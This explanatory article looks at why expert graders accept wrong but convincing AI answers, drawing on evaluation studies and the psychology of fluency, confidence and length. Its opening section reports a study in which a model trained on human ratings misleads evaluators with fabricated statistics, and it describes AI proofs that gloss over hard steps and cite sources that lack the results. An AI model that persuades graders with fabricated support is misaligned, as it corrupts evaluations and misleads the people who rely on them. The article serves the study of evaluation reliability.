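# Why experts miss errors in persuasive AI-generated reasoning, and how to measure it

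## What it means for an expert to accept a wrong answer

In expert grading, people with relevant knowledge judge whether an AI system's answer is correct. Developers use these judgements to compare systems and train new ones, and professionals make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether to act on an AI system's advice. A wrong answer that an expert accepts is then treated as correct, whether in a benchmark score or a patient's treatment, and nobody has much reason to check it again.

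*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes a clear case of an evaluator accepting a wrong answer. Evaluators received a long text, a question with two options, and a language model's choice with an argument for it. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which anyone can read free of charge. Option A was that the publications would improve overall, and option B was that publishers' funds would increase. The model chose B, which was wrong, and supported it with what it presented as quotations. According to these, a study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan had found that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one, and a later estimate put Australia's gain at $25.8 million a year, or 0.03 percent of gross domestic product. The evaluator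 agreed with the model and gave the "statistics" as a reason.

The evidence does not support the conclusion, because all the sums are gains to national economies, while option B concerns publishers' income. Wen and colleagues call the statistics fabricated, but even a checker who had found all of them in the text would have had no reason to accept B. The Australian figure also fails an arithmetic check, since $25.8 million is 0.03 percent of $86 billion, and Australia's economy in 2008 was more than ten times that size. Before it was trained on human ratings, the same model had also chosen B, but the flaw was much easier to see because its argument relied on the claim that publishers who stopped charging readers could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions.

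Specialists have the same difficulty with longer texts. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a test of ten research problems they had solved but not published. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten. Its chief scientist said the company believed six had a high chance of being correct (Scientific American, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Six days after the posting, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five. The company had changed its mind about problem 2, a question in representation theory, after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof.

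*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where such faults occur. In this second round of the test, AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that did not contain the result. A checker who spreads attention evenly over such a proof spends most of it on pages without errors.

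### Why people grade these answers

A computer can grade answers when an answer key exists. Each question in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, has an integer or a symbolic expression as its final answer, so a program can compare the model's answer with the stored one. Proofs have no such short form. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that a question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples. An answer that differs from the reference solution may therefore still be correct, and a human expert has to read it. Research reports present the same problem, as do diagnoses of living patients, for whom the truth may not be known for months, if ever.

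Formal verification removes part of the burden of checking a proof. In the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean proof; the company soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a significant error. Even when a proof passes in Lean, a reader must still confirm that the code and the paper make the same argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, did not match the written proof. Hansen nonetheless thought that the code captured a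 real solution. Human review comes first for another OpenAI result, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory in physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

Researchers check experts' judgments against reference labels, which are the best available verdicts on whether answers are correct. In these fields, the labels usually come from other experts with more time or knowledge. Experts do not always agree, which limits how reliable the labels are. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) measured agreement between experts on 48 olympiad solutions to which researchers had added subtle errors. The weighted kappa was 0.76, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

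The gap between experts and the answer key was wider in medicine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 difficult exam questions for *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of correct and flawed solutions with expert annotations. On 97 questions, neither clinician gave the answer in the official key. The clinicians may have erred, the key may have been wrong, or British and American practice may have differed. The researchers could not tell which, and left those questions out of their results.

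### Acceptance rates and their effect on a score

Once every answer has a reference label, two rates describe the graders' decisions. The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that graders accept as correct, and the true-acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct answers that they accept. The false-acceptance rate is called the false positive rate in some papers.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and graders accept 95 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones.

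| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| All answers | 73 | 27 | 100 |

The graders report a score of 73 percent for a system that is right 60 percent of the time. If p is the true share of correct answers, t the share of correct answers the graders accept, and f the share of wrong answers they accept, the reported score is pt + (1 − p)f, here 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73. Out of 100 answers, they accept 73, of which 16, or about 22 percent, are wrong. The graders still look respectable by a common measure, since they judged 81 of the 100 answers correctly. If only the system's wrong answers became more convincing, raising f to 60 percent, the reported score would rise to 81 percent with no more correct answers. Someone who knows f and t can also use the formula to estimate the true score from the reported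 one.

Published values of f depend on which wrong answers the researchers count. Wen and colleagues computed theirs only on questions that both versions of their model got wrong, so that they could compare the two versions on the same questions.

A study must also define "wrong." In First Proof's second round, referees chose among four ratings, and a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, which could include fixing a few easily corrected errors. A stricter standard can change the result. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review before an AI checking tool called OSVerify found at least one nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. The internal reviewers therefore accepted eleven wrong answers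 if the proof must be correct, but none if only the conclusion must be true.

### Rejecting an answer and finding its error

A grader can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason, so the detection rate is a narrower measure, the share of errors that a reviewer identifies. In the example above, the graders rejected 24 of the 40 wrong answers. If each wrong answer contained one error and the graders named that error in only 10 cases, their detection rate would be 25 percent. Recchia and colleagues observe that most research on AI oversight has measured verdicts, and far less has measured whether judges find the true problem. They doubt that good verdicts alone will carry over to new material, because a judge may reach them through habits that stop working as problems get harder.

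*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a mistaken criticism of one proof. An early audit reported that a condition in a lemma appeared to refer to the probability of success where the argument needed the probability of failure. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over one symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The revised audit withdrew the claim. If the proof had been wrong somewhere else, the same complaint would have led to a correct rejection without detecting the actual error.

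Researchers can ask graders to identify an error as well as give a verdict. In the programming part of *FindTheFlaws*, an annotator who judged a program wrong had to supply a test case that it failed. For the science questions, validators prepared flawed solutions with one unambiguous first error, so researchers can check whether a later reviewer names the same step. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct conclusion. Recchia and colleagues collected 648 model-written explanations that gave the right verdict on whether a program worked, and annotators found problems in 323 of them.

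### Weak discrimination and lenient thresholds

A group of graders can have an f of 40 percent because they struggle to tell wrong answers from correct ones, or because they tell them apart fairly well but accept answers they are unsure about. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for work on radar and perception, separates these two causes. In its model, each answer gives the grader a stronger or weaker impression of correctness, and the grader accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. Correct answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold leads the grader to accept some wrong answers or reject some correct ones.

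Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. If both distributions are normal and equally wide, d′ = z(t) − z(f), where z converts a proportion to the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The position of the threshold is c = −½[z(t) + z(f)]. A c of zero is neutral between the two kinds of mistake, and a negative c is lenient. For the graders in the 100-answer example, d′ is 1.90 and c is −0.70.

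| Graders | t | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group in the example | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Same group, neutral threshold | 83% | 17% | 1.90 | 0 |
| Less able group | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Less able group, strict threshold | 33% | 17% | 0.51 | 0.70 |

Telling the first group to be stricter could lower its f from 40 to 17 percent while it still accepted 83 percent of the correct answers. The less able group could reach the same f only by rejecting two thirds of the correct answers, so it needs more knowledge or better ways to check answers. If a study reports f without t, readers cannot tell which remedy applies.

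The threshold for acceptance depends partly on the study's design. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that an answer was correct, on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent, and treated anything above 50 as acceptance. Had they required 100 percent, the same responses would have given lower f and t. They also designed the payments to discourage answers of 50 percent. In the programming task, an evaluator who chose 50 percent earned $2, while one who had no idea but declared full confidence that the answer was right or wrong would earn either $9 or $1, an average of $5. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as true probabilities.

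Graders' expectations of a system may also affect which answers they accept. Recchia and colleagues chose 319 medical questions so that the model, a version of GPT-4, was right on only 20 percent. One clinician, a medical resident, answered every question, and a pool of nine others shared a second set of answers. All could search the web, and they reported a median of 29 minutes per question. For the last 170 questions, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians how badly the model did. The resident's agreement with the model fell from 69.1 to 57.6 percent, and agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6 to 57.6 percent. The pool's agreement with both the model and the key stayed at about 54 percent, which suggests that the later questions were not simply easier. A stricter threshold for accepting answers would explain the resident's change, but this is one person, and the warning came at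 a fixed point rather than being randomly assigned. Over all 319 questions, the resident agreed with the model about 201 times, but the model was right only 64 times, so by the key the resident accepted at least 137 of 255 wrong answers, an f of 54 percent or more.

### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people with very different knowledge. In First Proof's second round, the people who wrote each problem suggested referees from its field. Thirty mathematicians served as referees, with two or three reading each solution. *FindTheFlaws* used six licensed American attorneys for its legal arguments and 20 validators, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, for its science questions. Its programming annotators were contractors whom the company Surge AI recruited for their coding skills.

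The "expert human subjects" in the study by Wen and colleagues were 35 readers from the freelance platform Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten minutes for each program. They were reasonable people to ask, since the reading task required no specialist training. But the study is weak evidence about a cardiologist reading a diagnosis or a number theorist refereeing a proof, and writers who cite it to claim that experts miss errors should say who the graders were.

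A professional qualification does not guarantee that an expert's knowledge fits the question. Most of the doctors in *FindTheFlaws* were licensed in Britain, but the exam was American. Individually, they agreed with its answer key 51 to 59 percent of the time.

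## Why easy reading and a confident tone are taken as signs of truth

Psychologists have long studied how people judge claims they cannot fully check. Some of this work concerns processing fluency, or how easy a text feels to read and understand. In *Relative Processing Fluency*, Wänke and Hansen (2015) describe how fluency affects many kinds of judgement. People tend to like things more when they are easy to perceive, and they are more likely to think a statement is true when it is easy to read.

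Ease of reading is sometimes a reasonable clue to truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) gives the example of a coherent and valid argument, which is easier to understand than an incoherent one and may deserve more trust. But high-contrast lettering or having seen the claim before can produce the same feeling of ease. Readers are more aware of the feeling than of its source, so they may take it as a sign of a good argument even when it has nothing to do with the argument's quality.

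Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether statements seem truer when the text is easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. The effect was small, with a d of about 0.13. This d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the d′ of signal detection theory.

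### Repetition

Repetition also makes statements easier to process. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (1977), Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible but unlikely to be familiar to most college students. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose significantly for statements repeated in every session, whether they were true or false, but did not change for statements that appeared only once. Psychologists call the effect of repetition on belief the illusory truth effect.

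*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues had estimated 0.49. Results varied widely between studies, and Ye and colleagues traced some of the variation to the type of statement and to what participants had to do when they first saw it. Some older papers reported too little to calculate an effect size without strong assumptions, so the average is probably less precise than the interval suggests.

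Repetition raises the ratings of true and false statements alike, so its effect is more like a lenient threshold than a loss of knowledge. Suppose easier reading strengthened a grader's impression of every answer by a quarter of a standard deviation. The graders in the earlier 100-answer example would then accept 97 percent of the correct answers instead of 95 percent, and 50 percent of the wrong ones instead of 40 percent. Their d′ would stay at 1.90, while c would move from −0.70 to −0.95. The quarter is illustrative because the published effect sizes mostly compare average ratings and do not translate directly into this model. But the example shows that a small shift can lead graders to accept many more wrong answers when they already accept nearly all the correct ones.

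The effect also depends on what else people are reading. Dechêne and colleagues found in 2009 that repetition raised truth ratings more when participants judged a mixture of repeated and new claims than when every claim was repeated. The same may be true of legibility. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, which holds that an easily read statement seems truer partly because its ease is surprising after several statements that were hard to read. If so, polish would raise an answer's rating more when the grader also reads rougher answers than when every answer is polished.

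### Whether knowledge protects

These effects can occur even when readers know the facts. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised truth ratings for statements on matters participants already knew about, as well as for unfamiliar ones. For example, reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean could make the claim seem truer even to someone who knows that the Pacific is larger.

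Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people judge whether a statement is true. In the knowledge-first model, a person finds the relevant fact in memory with probability K and answers correctly. Ease of reading matters only when this search fails, so the chance of accepting a false statement is at most 1 − K. In the fluency-first model, the statement feels right with probability F and the person accepts it without consulting memory, so the chance of accepting a false statement is at least F, however much the person knows. If K is 90 percent and F is 20 percent, a reader accepts at most 10 percent of false statements under the first model and at least 20 percent under the second.

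The fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) applied revised versions of both models to seven existing data sets, and neither fitted clearly better. The revised knowledge-first model allows that people may find it harder to recognise a falsehood than to confirm a truth. Someone who knows that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day can match a true statement directly to that memory. The false statement that they sleep at night is a poorer prompt for the memory, and the reader must also notice the contradiction.

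The same research team then ran two experiments to test the models against each other. In the first, 198 online participants rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements, half of them repeats, as true or false. Repetition increased acceptance of true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, of plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and of obviously implausible falsehoods by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, while the fluency-first model fitted them poorly.

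In the second experiment, 126 German students received a hint before each statement. For a claim about whether a glider or a helicopter flies without an engine, a useful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Useful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than the other model, although the data departed significantly from both models' predictions. Knowledge therefore seems to limit the effect without removing it. However, both experiments tested general knowledge, and specialists' knowledge of their field may offer more protection.

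### Learning to distrust ease

People may associate ease with truth because the two usually go together. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) tested this idea with a training phase that paired easy statements with falsehood. Participants then treated ease as a sign that a statement was false. In a further experiment, the training used colour contrast to vary ease, but the reversal also applied to statements that were easy because participants had seen them before.

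Readers may find it harder to stop trusting repeated claims than to stop trusting legible ones. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the link between ease and truth was harder to reverse when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. Graders could in principle learn to distrust polished answers in the same way, but only if they found out which of the answers they had accepted were wrong.

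A simpler precaution is to make people think about accuracy from the start. *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports that this stops repetition from making statements seem truer. It doesn't work in every case, though. The participants in the 1977 study judged truth in every session and still gave repeated statements higher ratings, possibly because most of them knew too little to check the statements.

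Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, found that warnings reduced the credibility that statements gained from repetition. The researchers also placed unfamiliar statements among others that were either blatantly true or blatantly false. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants found the unfamiliar statements more credible among the true ones, whether or not they had seen them before. Another experiment without any warning had the same result. If this carries over to longer texts, an error would seem more credible when surrounded by correct material, as in the First Proof solutions that worked through the routine parts in detail and skipped over the hardest steps.

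### Confidence as a clue

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) linked it to a social norm that people should express about as much confidence as they feel. Suppose two colleagues must choose between two options, and each has evidence the other hasn't seen. If both follow the norm and judge their own evidence well, they can usually do better by going with whoever is more confident, without comparing all the evidence.

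The value of this clue depends on how often a speaker sounds certain when right and when wrong. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after hearing certainty = prior odds × P(certain | right) / P(certain | wrong).

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the prior odds that it is right are 1. If the speaker sounds certain about 80 percent of the claims they get right and 20 percent of those they get wrong, then sounding certain about this claim raises the odds to 4, or an 80 percent chance of being right. If the speaker sounds certain about 80 percent of both, the chance stays at 50 percent. A listener who learned from the first speaker to treat certainty as a sign of truth will be far too trusting of the second.

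The second speaker may be honest but misjudge how much they know, or may have learned to write everything in the same confident style. Either way, the listener hears words that would be good evidence if they came from someone else.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people prefer advisers who sound surer than they should. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, which means that stocks given a particular chance of rising rose about that often. The other was overconfident, giving more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The second and third experiments also showed that an adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser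 was.

The participants in these experiments were students judging numerical forecasts by invented people, so we can infer little from them about how a specialist responds to a confident argument. According to a rival view, the calibration hypothesis, overconfident advisers eventually lose credibility. That requires listeners to find out whether the claims were right, as an investor can by checking a share price a year later. A referee who accepts a faulty proof may never learn of the error.

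### Irrelevant technical detail

Readers may also give an argument credit for technical material that adds nothing to it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave three groups short descriptions of psychological phenomena, each followed by a good or bad explanation, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. The groups were adults with no background in the subject, students taking a neuroscience course, and neuroscience experts. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant neuroscience. Experts did not, and in some cases found those explanations less satisfying.

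Other teams have obtained the same effect with text, but the evidence for brain images is weaker. A well-known 2008 paper reported that images of the brain are especially persuasive, but The Psychologist notes that the finding failed to replicate, and *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, a review of the evidence, found little support for it. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) describes an experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience text raised the ratings of explanations and adding a brain image made no further difference.

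*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) reports a similar test with mathematics. Online, 200 American adults who reported having a master's degree or a doctorate read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about job seekers with criminal records. They rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The symbols in the equation did not correspond to anything in either abstract. The table shows how much higher participants rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. The intervals are calculated from Eriksson's means and standard deviations.

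| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Adding the equation raised ratings by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation overall. Participants who had read over 100 research reports favoured the abstract with the equation at least as strongly as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson reports no effect among participants with medical degrees, but there were only 16, too few to rule out a gain as large as the one in the humanities and social sciences. He also did not test an irrelevant sentence without mathematics, so some of the gain could have come from the extra sentence itself.

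Eriksson suggests that people without mathematical training struggle to evaluate meaningless mathematics. He did not test that explanation, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The result for the mathematics, science and technology group offers only limited reassurance, because readers who recognised the equation as nonsense had good reason to lower the rating. The group's average fell by only 1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

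## How the confidence, length and polish of AI answers change acceptance

AI answers usually include several sentences of reasoning, so style has more opportunity to influence readers than it does in a trivia statement. Researchers can measure this influence by showing people the same answer in different forms and comparing how often they accept it. Most participants in these experiments have been lay readers. A 2026 study of answer length recruited professionals, but it gave them general reasoning problems rather than questions from their own fields.

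### Confidence

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and researchers use the chosen option's probability to measure the model's confidence. Readers normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how well this probability and readers' own estimates predicted whether an answer was correct.

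They looked at two properties of these estimates, calibration and discrimination. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and three readers estimate the chance that each answer is correct.

| Reader | Estimates | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are correct; 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are correct | 0 | 0.81 |

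Calibration error is the average gap between the estimates and the share of answers that are correct, after grouping answers with similar estimates. The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Reader B is perfectly calibrated but no use as a grader, because B's estimates don't help decide which answers to accept.

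Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 American adults through Prolific. Each judged 40 answers, either to exam questions ranging from school to professional level or to trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. Their average AUC was about 0.6 for each of the three models tested, while the models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. In the signal detection model, an AUC of 0.6 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35, which is lower than that of the less able graders in the earlier example. On the exam questions, participants tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

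In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the same answers. The other 179 participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, whichever model had written it. But the instructions also changed the content of the explanations. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was their velocity. The long confident explanation said that the carts would move at the same final velocity because they were joined. The long unsure one suggested that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Readers who doubted the unsure explanation may have been reacting to its argument as well as its tone.

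Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability, such as an unsure explanation for an answer with a low probability. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A grader only has to accept or reject the answer, so matched wording could help more in grading than it did in this task. But according to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), language models systematically fail to convey their uncertainty, so graders cannot count on the wording to match.

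The participants also rated their own knowledge of each exam topic. Those who expected to answer more than half of a topic's questions correctly were not measurably better at judging the model's answers. This is weak evidence about specialists, because the participants were members of the public rating themselves.

### Hedges in medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) changed much less of the text. They asked 404 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen so that most lay people would not know the answers. Three groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which was right on four questions and wrong on four, while a fourth group worked without AI. Everyone could search the web.

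For two of the groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" in half the answers with a hedge and left the rest unchanged. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was correct.

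Seeing an unhedged wrong answer from the AI made participants much more likely to choose it. Participants who saw only unhedged answers agreed with the AI on 67 percent of the questions it got wrong, while those without AI chose the same wrong answers 35 percent of the time. The table shows the results for the two groups that saw some hedges. The d′ and c values are calculated from Kim and colleagues' estimates of t and f.

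| Type of hedge in the group | Answer shown | t | f | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Unhedged | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First person | Hedged | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal | Unhedged | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal | Hedged | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Both kinds of hedge made participants stricter about accepting answers, but neither made them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Because the hedges were placed at random, they could hardly help with that unless they prompted people to check. They may have done so in the first-person group, whose members reported searching the web for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. The fall in d′ for impersonal hedges may be noise, since the study had only eight questions and this part of the analysis was exploratory.

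The group that saw first-person hedges also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge, 56 percent compared with 67 percent in the group that never saw a hedge. Occasional admissions of doubt may have made participants more wary of the system as a whole. In Kim and colleagues' preregistered analysis, first-person hedges reduced overall agreement with the AI from 81 to 75 percent. Impersonal hedges reduced it by less, and that reduction was not statistically significant.

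Other ways of showing uncertainty can have the opposite effect. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking the uncertainty of each token (a word or part of one) increased agreement with the AI. It warns that such marks can make people accept more answers without helping them find errors. A coarser display, which showed uncertainty at the level of relations, did not increase agreement, but people who saw it clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the display as a substitute for checking.

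### Length

Steyvers and colleagues varied length in the same experiment as confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. Yet the average AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence supported no difference between them. The extra text made these lay readers more willing to accept answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

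In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields including finance, healthcare, public administration and technology to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 test items were correct. The items were adapted from the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which employers use to assess job applicants. In one item, the task was to decide whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Eight answers were correct and seven contained planted errors. The researchers divided the answers, which ranged from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

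| Length of answer | t (95% interval) | f (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% (53 to 85) | 76% (58 to 87) |
| Medium | 81% (72 to 88) | 46% (29 to 64) |
| Long | 80% (54 to 93) | 69% (51 to 83) |

Participants accepted correct answers at about the same rate regardless of length, but they accepted far fewer wrong answers of medium length than short or long ones. They accepted short wrong answers about as often as short correct ones. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that people would do best with medium-length answers. They suggest that designers limit the length of AI output unless users ask for more detail.

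The evidence for an ideal length is weak. The seven wrong answers were split across three length groups, so each group had only two or three. One or two obvious errors that fell in the medium group by chance would produce the same results. The statistical model allowed for differences in question difficulty, but it cannot fully separate difficulty from length because each question appeared at only one length. The longest answers were also much shorter than a proof or a research report.

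The high acceptance rates are more informative, because participants needed no outside knowledge to catch these errors. The researchers planted each error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so the answer contradicted itself. Some participants noticed, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The question asked only whether the response was correct, so others may have approved an answer because its reasoning was sound. Even so, professionals who regularly did analytical work accepted most of the short and long answers whose conclusions did not follow from the reasoning.

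### Polish

*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether fluent language makes experts less likely to detect an error in an AI decision aid's analysis. The aid's fluency varies between groups, while its analysis, which includes a deliberate logical error, stays the same. The abstract lists only "expected contributions" and gives no sample size or results, so it presents the idea that eloquence misleads experts as a hypothesis and is not yet evidence for it.

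*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) provides some observational evidence on what people overlook in well-presented answers. Three evaluators graded answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written them. The evaluators belonged to the six-person research team, all academics in communication technology. Most of the questions were about everyday matters such as travel, public services and news events.

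The evaluators tended to count references and gave less attention to whether the sources existed or supported the claims. They also gave credit for material that did not fit the question, and rarely reported it as irrelevant. In one case, a user who could travel only in mid-May wanted to see cherry blossom in Japan. Le Chat recommended cherry blossom festivals held at other times and mentioned only at the end that most of the blossom would be over. Oliveira and colleagues think that readers skim for familiar names and keywords, and are less likely to check facts, dates and causal claims once an answer seems to be on topic.

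In the last round, the evaluators' task was to look for errors, and some questions were about things that did not exist. When asked about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction. The correct opening may have reassured them about the rest.

Asking evaluators to score separate qualities did not solve the problem, because they often confused one criterion with another. For instance, they marked an answer down for correctness because it lacked depth. One evaluator gave an answer about a train journey the lowest mark for relevance, another gave it the middle mark and the third gave it the highest. Even when a grading form asks about accuracy and presentation separately, the accuracy score may still partly reflect presentation.

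Three evaluators from the research team are too few to show how common these habits are. The answers also differed in content as well as style, so the study can't show that polish caused the evaluators to miss errors. The evaluators were academics, but most of the questions were outside their research areas.

### Preference leaderboards

People's votes on AI models' answers provide much more data, though they record which answer people prefer, not whether they think it is correct. On the website Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference in strengths.

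Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to this calculation. With length as the only style feature, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)),

where z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is the weight that voters give to it. Suppose two models are equally strong, but A writes 600 tokens and B writes 200, so z is 0.5. If γ were 1, A would win 62 percent of the votes. An unadjusted ranking would treat those extra wins as a sign that A was the stronger model, while the adjusted one would attribute them to length. Li and colleagues estimated the strengths and the style weights together from the votes, and also included the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

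Length had by far the largest effect of these features. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, published the adjusted rankings in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On a set of hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. These models are now old, but other leaderboards now use the method. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, formatting and loading time, and its September 2025 ranking put GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second.

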